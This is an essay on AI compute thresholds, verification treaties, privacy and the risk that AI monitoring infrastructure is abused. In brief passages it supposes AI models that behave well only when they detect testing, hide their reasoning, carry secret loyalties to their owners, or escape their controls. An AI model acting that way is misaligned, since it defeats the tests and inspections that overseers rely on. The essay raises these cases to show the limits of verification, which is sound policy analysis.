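On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders new reason to doubt that training compute shows how capable a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

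The next day, in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. According to the post, Anthropic had clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training. Another commenter pointed out that "most" left room for the company's strongest models to have used more. Even so, a covert project with last year's second-best model could still be dangerous.

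Laws and treaties often use the number of operations used to train a model to decide whether it needs attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. If developers use more compute every year, a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models as well as dangerous ones. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 for this reason. But if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it.

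Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut that to a third each year. After two years it would take about 10^25, which a hidden site with only about 1,000 H100s could perform in under a year. The building would be hard to tell from a hospital in satellite images. Regulators could keep lowering the computing threshold for inspection, but each reduction would give them more sites to inspect and burden more innocent users.

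Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The number of operations in a successful training run leaves out the failed experiments before it, and a company also needs chips to run many copies of the finished model. Counting a country's chips can therefore reveal more about what it could do than measuring any single run. A project with 1,000 chips might copy a known model, but it would struggle to overtake a company with a million.

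Publishing research would weaken this protection, because a covert project could copy the successful recipe, skip most of the experiments and spend its chips on the final training run. Plan A's limits on algorithm research would reduce this problem. But the 10% estimate predates Anthropic's disclosure, and I would now put the risk higher because frontier training runs appear to have been smaller than many outsiders assumed.

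Developers could base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, instead of on compute. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure. A lab would stop at each limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss falls as algorithms improve, so tracking it would capture progress that counting operations misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also need access to the model to check its loss, which would require more openness than counting chips.

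### MIRI's draft treaty

To address better algorithms, MIRI proposes restricting research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications.

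The treaty's limits are much lower than those in most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the figure Anthropic disclosed, and further training of existing models above 10^23. It would also monitor runs above 10^22. Two other proposals would ban training only above 10^27 but would require licences from 10^25.

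Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Such a low threshold seems justified because, at the speed assumed earlier, 100 chips could reach 10^24 operations in ten months, while 16 would need about five years. Inspectors would have chips switched off if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, and would keep checking that they stayed off. The treaty would also halt production at any chip factory that inspectors couldn't track.

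The treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training models with far fewer chips could do both. If the ban worked, the limits would last longer because fewer people would be looking for ways around them.

Unlike Plan A, MIRI's draft wouldn't publish methods that covert projects can use. But chip inspections can't detect a researcher working out a new algorithm on paper. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that the draft would also use whistleblowers, interviews and monitoring of where researchers work. It would therefore monitor people as well as chips, which would bring back many of the objections to wider surveillance.

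The low limits also make hidden chips matter more. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which satellites can't find. MIRI's draft would have to rely on factory records, informants and the research ban to keep a few missed servers harmless. MIRI thinks its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admits that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

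### What chip monitoring can't show

Even perfect chip records wouldn't reveal what goals a model has learned. If two companies used the same number of chips for the same time, their records could match even if one trained its model to be honest and the other taught its model, perhaps by accident, to hide its reasoning. The records also wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, because a company can use training data that favours its owner without using extra chips.

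Verification could go further than counting operations. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to confirm which model a company trained and then run agreed tests on it without seeing its weights. This would prevent a company from testing one model and deploying another. A treaty could require a model to pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. But Baker and colleagues caution that somebody still has to establish whether passing the test means the model is safe. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, inspectors will correctly confirm that it passed, but the result will be misleading.

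Chip monitoring would be similarly unhelpful in Plan A's imagined dispute over continual learning. Inspectors could confirm that the Chinese company had kept within its compute limit, but not whether letting models learn after release was dangerous. The two governments would need to understand the method and study how the models behaved to judge that. With chip records alone, the Americans might not even know there was an issue to raise.

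How much openness an agreement needs depends on what it tries to do. A freeze requires the least, because inspectors only have to check that nobody is training large models. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of Plan A that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce. Plan A as written lets models improve in stages, so regulators would repeatedly have to decide whether the next stage was safe. Chip monitoring could stop a company from moving ahead without permission, but regulators would need to see much more than its chips to decide whether to give permission.

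## Who would have to consent, and would they?

Even a narrow agreement about chips needs the consent of several parties. A government has to let its rival's inspectors into the country, and a company has to let them into its data centre. People whose work and conversations pass through the machines have to accept some monitoring, or a law has to impose it on them. Some of these parties could refuse more easily than others.

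| Party | What it might have to reveal | What refusal would mean | Could a law replace its agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Where the chips are, military AI work, how officials regulate | No deal | No, because nobody can compel a great power |
| Companies and shareholders | Methods, test results and plans | Fines, or losing a licence or access to chips | Mostly, though owners might demand compensation |
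| Employees | What they do on work computers and what they know | Changing jobs | Mostly, if it leaves their private lives alone |
| Users | Possibly their conversations with AI | Doing without the best AI | Yes, but this needs the strongest justification |
| People in countries outside the deal | The same as users, plus their governments' business | Losing access to foreign AI | Only their own country's law, which may not reach the data |

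### What privacy protects

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people expect information to follow the norms of the setting it came from, which she calls *contextual integrity*. She rejects the division of information into private and public. Five things describe any flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness in confidence. If the doctor sells the same facts to her employer, the doctor wrongs her by changing the recipient and the terms.

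Nissenbaum presumes that an information flow is wrong if it breaks established norms, but thinks it can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting, and wider moral and political values, better than the old practice did.

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab messages a colleague that a safety test has failed. Passing the message to an auditor resembles how airlines and nuclear plants already handle safety records. Publishing it would be a bigger change, normal in academic science but not in commercial research. If the engineer also uses her work laptop to write to her brother about his depression, neither the auditor nor the public should read that message. Plan A's public log of researchers' computer use would need a rule to separate these two kinds of message.

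Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more concerned with what recipients can do with the information. Her *Privacy Is Power* (2020) argues that whoever knows a lot about people can predict and influence them. She expects the rich to rule if companies hold everyone's data, and some form of authoritarianism if governments hold it. Like Schneier's argument about power, this supports opening labs and governments to the public, but not opening the public to them.

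Nissenbaum's approach gives less guidance where norms haven't settled. People use the same chatbot as a search engine, a diary and a doctor, and each of those has different rules about who may see what a person shares.

### Labs, ministries and homes

Companies have tried to claim a right to privacy. The American freedom of information law has an exemption for "personal privacy", and AT&T argued that it covered government documents about the company. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2011. European law gives companies more protection. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), French investigators had seized documents without a court's permission, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the right to respect for one's home can cover business premises.

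The European case protects companies against arbitrary searches, which is a good reason to require inspectors to follow rules. But it doesn't give companies the same interest in privacy as people, who have intimate lives and can be humiliated by exposure. A company has secrets that protect its investments, customers and staff, and a government can weigh these interests against public safety or compensate the company for the loss. Similarly, some of a state's secrets protect its citizens from attack, but the state can't justify hiding its mistakes from them by saying it is for their sake.

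This is why opening a lab to inspection needs less justification than opening a home. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a New York junkyard, partly because owners in closely regulated industries can expect less privacy. The same reasoning wouldn't have justified a warrantless search of the owner's house.

Data centres complicate the distinction because they hold both kinds of information. A company's training code is a business record, but its servers may also store what millions of people typed in private. A right to inspect the code shouldn't include a right to read what users typed. Anthropic already keeps the two apart for METR's embedded team, so this is practical at least on that scale.

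### The trouble with "I agree"

The usual way to make monitoring users legitimate is to ask for their consent. The law professor Daniel Solove calls this *privacy self-management*, and in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) he explains why it fails even when people are sensible and companies are honest.

People generally don't read the terms they agree to, and they wouldn't have time to read them all. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website an American visited would take more than 200 hours a year. Helen Nissenbaum has pointed out that shorter notices don't solve this, because a notice brief enough to read leaves out the details that matter.

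Even a careful reader can't foresee what someone will later do with the data. Solove worries mainly about aggregation, in which harmless facts given to different companies at different times can reveal something sensitive once somebody combines them. A user who asks an AI about a recipe, a bus route and a medicine can't judge what someone could learn from them with a better model in five years.

One person's choice also exposes others. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). They cited research on Facebook users at an American university, which found that if as few as 20% disclosed certain facts about themselves, an analyst could often infer the same facts about the rest with over 80% accuracy. With chatbots, the exposure can be more direct. Someone who asks how to support a suicidal friend discloses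 the friend's condition without the friend having been asked for consent.

Refusing may also mean giving up too much to be a real choice. This problem would be worse under Plan A, which predicts that most of the economy will run on AI. The plan bans new advanced open-weight models and caps the computing power that companies may use with a guarantee of *zero data retention*, meaning that they won't store users' requests. The worldwide cap is the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. The equivalent of a further 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, only about one request in a million would get the full guarantee if each request took the same amount of computing.

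Defenders of the plan reply that very few people run their own models now, and that companies would compete on privacy once they could no longer compete on having the cleverest model. Critics compare private AI to encryption, which protects even those who don't use it. If enough ordinary people encrypt their messages, a government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who becomes a target can switch to it. Daniel Kokotajlo says that Plan A would still work fairly well without the open-weights ban and with much more zero data retention. Both changes would make users' consent mean more, because they would have alternatives. But dropping the ban would make it easier for terrorists to use AI to engineer a pandemic.

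Solove doesn't conclude that governments should simply forbid risky uses of data, because that would take away choices people might reasonably want to make, which is the dilemma in his title. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he suggests treating most consent to data collection as a fiction that gives a company only limited permission. The company would still owe its users loyalty and have to avoid unreasonable risks, whatever they had agreed to. Salomé Viljoen goes further in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that because data about one person is useful mainly for what it reveals about others, the people affected should decide through democratic institutions what it may be used for.

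### Can a vote stand in for consent?

Democracies already collect information, such as tax returns and census forms, without each person's consent, and few people think taxpayers should be able to opt out. A legislature could require transparency from AI labs on the same basis.

Two European cases suggest that monitoring the public would need legal limits as well as majority approval. In 1983 West Germany's constitutional court halted a census that parliament had ordered. It ruled that people have a right to "informational self-determination", which the state may override only through a clear law with a stated purpose, and only as far as that purpose requires. The census went ahead in 1987 with better safeguards. In a 2016 referendum, 65.5% of Swiss voters backed a law that let the intelligence service search internet traffic crossing the border, but in 2025 a Swiss federal court found the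 law's safeguards inadequate.

Minorities need such limits most, because monitoring rarely burdens everyone equally. If a system that searches AI conversations for bomb-making wrongly flags Arabic speakers twice as often as other people, they will receive a disproportionate share of the police visits, while most voters will simply be safer. A vote can't settle whether that is fair, since the people with the least to lose would win it. Courts, published error rates and a right to challenge mistakes would help. So would monitoring only labs, whose employees are less likely to belong to a group that voters fear.

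Foreigners have no vote on the surveillance laws that affect them. The Swiss law covered messages to and from people abroad who couldn't take part in the referendum. American law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas without individual warrants. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance in court. If most of the world's AI ran in American and Chinese data centres, a law passed in Washington would affect far more people than can vote in American elections.

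Opinion polls show strong support for controls on AI companies, though the ones below predate the incidents of 2026. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, asked American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts.

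In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. But 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI.

People feel differently about their homes. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked Americans whether they would favour government surveillance cameras in every household to reduce domestic violence, abuse and other illegal activity. Only 14% favoured them and 75% opposed them, although support reached 29% among those under 30.

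None of these questions mentioned Chinese inspectors or publishing research, and people often support a safety measure until they hear its drawbacks. The results fit the moral distinction between labs and homes, but they don't show that the public supports Plan A.

### What companies stand to lose

Companies' main reason to refuse openness is that their secrets are worth money, and American law treats a trade secret as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation if the government disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company had no such claim if it submitted the data in return for permission to sell pesticides when the law already stated that the government could disclose it.

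This has limits. When Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand so that the state could publish them, a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the requirement took the companies' property without compensation. Congress could therefore probably make future access to chips or customers conditional on disclosure, but a law that published every existing method overnight would invite expensive lawsuits.

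Foreign inspectors would raise another legal problem, which Congress has handled before. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to ask a plant's owner for permission. If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant before the international inspectors can go in.

Companies that want to share information face a different obstacle in antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, even for purposes that sound public-spirited. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. They had agreed to share their pollution patents without charge, so none of them could profit by inventing something first. They settled and agreed to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than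 the law required.

Similarly, Plan A would deliberately weaken the incentive to invent, though it aims to slow dangerous methods rather than safety equipment. If labs agreed to this privately, a prosecutor might treat the agreement as a cartel. A law that required them to share would largely remove the problem, because they would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. Governments can also approve narrower arrangements in advance. In 2020 the Justice Department let six drug companies share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for COVID-19, so long as they didn't discuss prices. Even a lab that favours openness may therefore prefer a legal requirement to a voluntary agreement, especially since the requirement would also bind its rivals.

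So far companies have mostly accepted disclosure to a few people who promise confidentiality. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Some labs have since allowed embedded assessors and signed the White House's voluntary accord. But they have kept some control over what the public learns, and no leading American lab has offered to publish its training methods as it develops them.

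Shareholders wouldn't normally vote on whether a lab shares information. They could replace directors who gave away valuable secrets, or sue them, but a lawsuit would be hard to win if the directors were complying with a law.

Employees can have more influence than their contracts suggest. In theory they agree to monitoring when they take the job, but European data protection authorities generally don't regard such consent as free, because an employee who refuses may suffer for it. Top AI researchers are in a better position. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days. Researchers who objected to having their work published could make a similar threat, but a data-centre technician couldn't. An engineer with relatives in China also couldn't easily refuse an interview with Chinese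 inspectors if her employer had already agreed to it, so a treaty would need to let individuals decline certain questions without losing their jobs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the two sides' first AI dialogue within their trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

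Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council to AI. Both governments promised "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due in November.

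In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

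The incident channel is a very limited form of mutual disclosure. Each government would decide what was serious enough to report, and the other would have no way to check. Nothing announced so far would let either country's inspectors into the other's data centres. Still, a warning that a model had escaped its controls could stop the other government from mistaking a resulting cyberattack for a deliberate one.

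The leaders' public positions are further apart than their agreements suggest. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" it. Reports differ on whether he meant "robust" regulation (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026) or "globalist" regulation (Anadolu Agency, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026), but a treaty like Plan A would be both.

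Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had also said in September that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. China's government risks little by making such statements while the United States refuses global rules. They don't show that it would open its own labs, let alone allow its citizens to examine how it regulates those labs.

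*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and the two have published reports on how each side defines terms, including those used in AI safety. Inspectors would need that groundwork, but scholars can't consent for their governments.

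### Would either side sign something bigger?

Plan A predicts that China will want a deal because it would otherwise fall behind and lose its power. Critics doubt that China sees itself that way. In the summer of 2026 American models were perhaps eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but China led in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising country may see no reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

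Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that these concessions are the most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Kokotajlo concedes part of this. His argument for why China would want a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he replies that the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the country that is falling behind generally does.

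That reply explains why one side might want a deal at any given time, but a deal needs both sides to want it at once. A simple calculation shows when they might. Suppose that the winner of the race gets a prize worth 1, that racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that a deal would remove this risk and divide the prize. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to it. If China agrees with that forecast, racing is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to China. Both would then gain from any deal that gave the United States between 64% and 84% of the prize.

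If China puts its own chance of winning at 60%, racing is worth 0.48 to it. The two countries together then demand 1.12 of a prize worth 1, so no division satisfies both. A deal becomes possible again only if both put the risk of disaster above about 29%. The United States would accept an equal split only if it put the risk at 37.5% or more.

Real governments don't calculate like this, and a deal wouldn't remove all the danger. But the example suggests that fear of the technology itself does more to produce an agreement than fear of falling behind, which makes only one side more willing to agree. It also suggests that limited transparency could help before any treaty, because countries that could see each other's real progress would be less likely to overrate their chances. However, a country that learned it was further ahead than it had thought would demand more in return for agreeing.

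Governments' views can change quickly. In January 2020 few people expected democracies to order months of lockdown, but by April many democracies had done so. A serious AI accident could make an invasive treaty acceptable to them, but governments that negotiated in a panic might pay less attention to the privacy of people who weren't part of the talks.

### Countries without a seat

Britain wants a wider group of countries to agree on basic principles. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

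The compact could extend the American and Chinese promise about incidents to the rest of the G20 and add the independent checks that the bilateral channel lacks. It is still a proposal, and both Trump and Xi would have to agree to it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't yet require.

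A deal between the United States and China alone would be easier to negotiate but harder to justify to everyone else. One commenter on Plan A argued that any plan that protects the public from concentrated power could drop that protection and work just as well for the governments carrying it out. Two governments that agreed to inspect each other's data centres would gain little by promising not to read foreigners' requests. Kokotajlo's side answers that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium including several democracies would be much better than a single dictator. But that depends on the democracies having enough influence to insist on the protections.

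A few countries would have bargaining power, because any scheme that tracks chips from the factory needs their cooperation. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make the essential machines, processors and memory. Their governments could demand privacy for their citizens, or a place on the inspection teams, before opening the factories. Kenya or Peru would have no such bargaining power, even though their citizens' conversations would pass through the same data centres.

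## How could the monitoring be abused?

Suppose that in 2034 a nurse in Ohio asks an AI to help her organise a strike. Under Plan A, her request would almost certainly run in a data centre with monitoring equipment on its cables, because the deal would move nearly all AI chips to such sites. The equipment would be there to detect secret training runs, but an official with access to the same cables might use it to learn about the strike.

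The critic 1a3orn thinks these taps would make it technically trivial for a government to read anything people sent to an AI. The AI Futures Project expects most of the economy to run on AI by then, so those messages would include companies' plans and politicians' election strategies.

### How much AI use would be private?

Plan A protects users mainly through zero data retention, but 1a3orn points out that very little computing would have it. Under the caps described in the last section, full zero data retention would cover 100,000 of roughly 100 billion H100-equivalents, or about one in a million. Another 100 million would run with the probabilistic version, under which most requests would presumably go unrecorded.

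That fits the plan's forecasts for the mid-2030s. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 and a limit of fourfold growth a year. If American capacity grew that fast, it would reach 80 billion in 2034 and pass 100 billion in 2035. Even in 2032, the fully private tier would be only 1/50,000 of American capacity.

Ordinary conversation would be more private than these fractions imply. At the speed assumed earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, 200 million tokens a second, the fully private tier could produce about 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words, a day for each of eight billion people. That is enough to draft the nurse's leaflet but far too little for an AI agent that works all day. 1a3orn adds that only comparatively weak models would qualify.

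The probabilistic tier is a thousand times larger, so most people's privacy would depend on how strong its guarantee was. Someone who made 5,000 requests a year would have about five on file if companies kept one request in a thousand, and about 500 if they kept one in ten. Given the caps, Astral Codex Ten is too generous when it presents Plan A as the only way to stop companies reading people's chats. It bases that claim on the plan's call for zero data retention in consumer AI.

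The taps wouldn't have to reveal what anyone wrote, because inspectors could receive only hashes. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the company would have to keep the original records for later checks, and a company that deleted every request immediately would have nothing to show inspectors. This may be one reason why Plan A rations zero data retention, which makes it harder to catch a company that is hiding a training run.

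The equipment could also serve other purposes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls its design a "versatile platform" and says it could check, among other things, that operators run only approved models and avoid blacklisted uses. A government that wanted to blacklist the use of AI to organize labor strikes could do so with the same equipment.

### Is the alternative any better?

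Companies already monitor their users. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Astral Codex Ten recounts that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided the posts didn't meet their threshold for doing so.

American law gives users little protection once a record exists. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the constitutional right against self-incrimination covers compelled testimony, but not the contents of documents people created voluntarily. Chatbot prompts probably count as such documents. A company's promise to delete them may not help either. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats users had deleted, because they might be evidence in the *New York Times*'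 copyright lawsuit. The order lasted until September. It didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve.

One defender of Plan A asked whether it would change much, since the American government can in theory already obtain any conversation with a company's model. Another commenter replied that officials now have to ask the company for particular records and give a reason, so an official with an improper motive has to lie to someone outside the government. Direct access to the hardware would remove that step. I find this convincing, because a company that receives a strange request can refuse it, challenge it in court or tell a journalist.

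Daniel Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse if the United States raced China or tried to sabotage it. In either case, he says, fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see much less of how anyone trained or regulated it. The only alternative he exempts is shutting down AI development altogether. 1a3orn responds that Plan A contains elaborate threats to keep governments in the chip deal but nothing similar to make them follow the privacy rules, which amount to "a hope, which is not a plan". Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

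Kokotajlo's comparison is plausible, since a government that controlled the only frontier AI would face few obstacles to misusing it. But it doesn't answer 1a3orn's objection. The United States would have a reason to retaliate if China cheated on the chip deal, because the cheating would put it in danger, but it would lose nothing if China read its own citizens' messages.

### A model on your own machine

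People who don't trust such promises can now download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Plan A would stop companies from training new advanced open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this would limit freedom but denies that it is surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers for old models.

1a3orn worries that people would lose private ways to use AI. A medium-sized company can run an open model on servers it physically controls. Customers without servers can buy access from firms such as Tinfoil, which compete to offer the most private service. As the last section explained, critics also think these private options protect people who don't use them, as encryption does.

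Plan A's defenders expect competition to replace this protection. The plan predicts that, because companies would have to publish their algorithms, about ten developers in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035. One defender suggests that European governments would want to use each other's AI for state secrets, so they would set up reliable joint audits to check for spying. Ordinary customers who cared about privacy could then choose the same audited provider.

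1a3orn doubts that Europe would offer foreigners the service it built for its own officials. Even if it did, the nurse in Ohio might not be able to reach it. Astral Codex Ten points out that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they comply. She could get around the block with software that disguises her location, but most people wouldn't know how.

Lifting the ban on open weights would restore less privacy than either side implies, because Plan A would also move AI chips into monitored data centres. A company could download the best open model but would have to run it in one of those data centres, since consumer hardware can handle only smaller models. For open weights to protect privacy, the plan would have to let people keep some powerful chips outside the monitored sites, which would also make covert projects easier to hide.

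Governments may ban advanced open models even without Plan A. 1a3orn sees little chance that governments will tolerate them throughout the development of superintelligence, but no reason to stop defending the models. Kokotajlo suggests that better defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst pandemics that terrorists could engineer with such models.

### What governments did with earlier powers

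From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a series of secret operations to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations, the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan. A Senate investigation, the Church Committee, later counted 2,370 approved actions. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from bugged hotel rooms, along with an anonymous letter that he took as encouragement to kill himself.

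No official overseer stopped COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert program against domestic political groups. In March 1971, activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the program seven weeks later. Congress investigated in 1975, and in 1978 it created a secret court to approve national security wiretaps.

That court now also supervises Section 702, a 2008 law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI misused the database more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021. Agents looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George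 Floyd, and one agent searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Oversight worked better in this case, though slowly. Justice Department reviewers found the improper searches in the FBI's own records and reported them to the court. The FBI then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. The last figure may be too low, because officials later discovered that nobody had been counting the searches agents made with a filtering tool.

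Congress has been reluctant to go further. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 until April 2026. If the law expires, the agencies can continue collecting until the court's yearly approvals run out. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that searches for a US resident's messages had violated the Constitution, but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

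Spyware has been harder for official overseers to control. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that someone had used its calling feature to attack about 1,400 phones with Pegasus, a program that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The targets included journalists and human rights campaigners. WhatsApp sued, and in 2025 a jury awarded it about $168 million. The judge later cut most of that award but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

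In January 2025 WhatsApp sent warnings about spyware from the company Paragon to about 90 people, including journalists. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee confirmed that Italian agencies had used the spyware on migrant-rights activists. The committee found no evidence that the agencies had used it on Francesco Cancellato, a news editor who had received one of the warnings, and nobody has established who did.

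We know about these cases because somebody exposed them, so we can't tell from them how often abuse stays hidden. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, and a private company exposed the spyware. Official overseers found most of the abuse themselves only in the case of Section 702, and they could do so because the FBI's system recorded each search and people outside the FBI could check the records.

### When reading becomes cheap

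These agencies also had to decide whom to watch, because people had to read or listen to what they collected. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, in a country of 16 million, and still couldn't follow everyone.

AI removes much of the limit that human labor places on surveillance. Suppose 100 million people each exchange 5,000 tokens a day with chatbots. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, so reading it all would take more than three million analysts. At ten cents per million tokens, a price companies already charged for small models in 2025, AI could read it all for $50,000 a day. It could also reread old records whenever an official thought of a new question.

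Mass surveillance was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance but wouldn't accept restrictions beyond those in law. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

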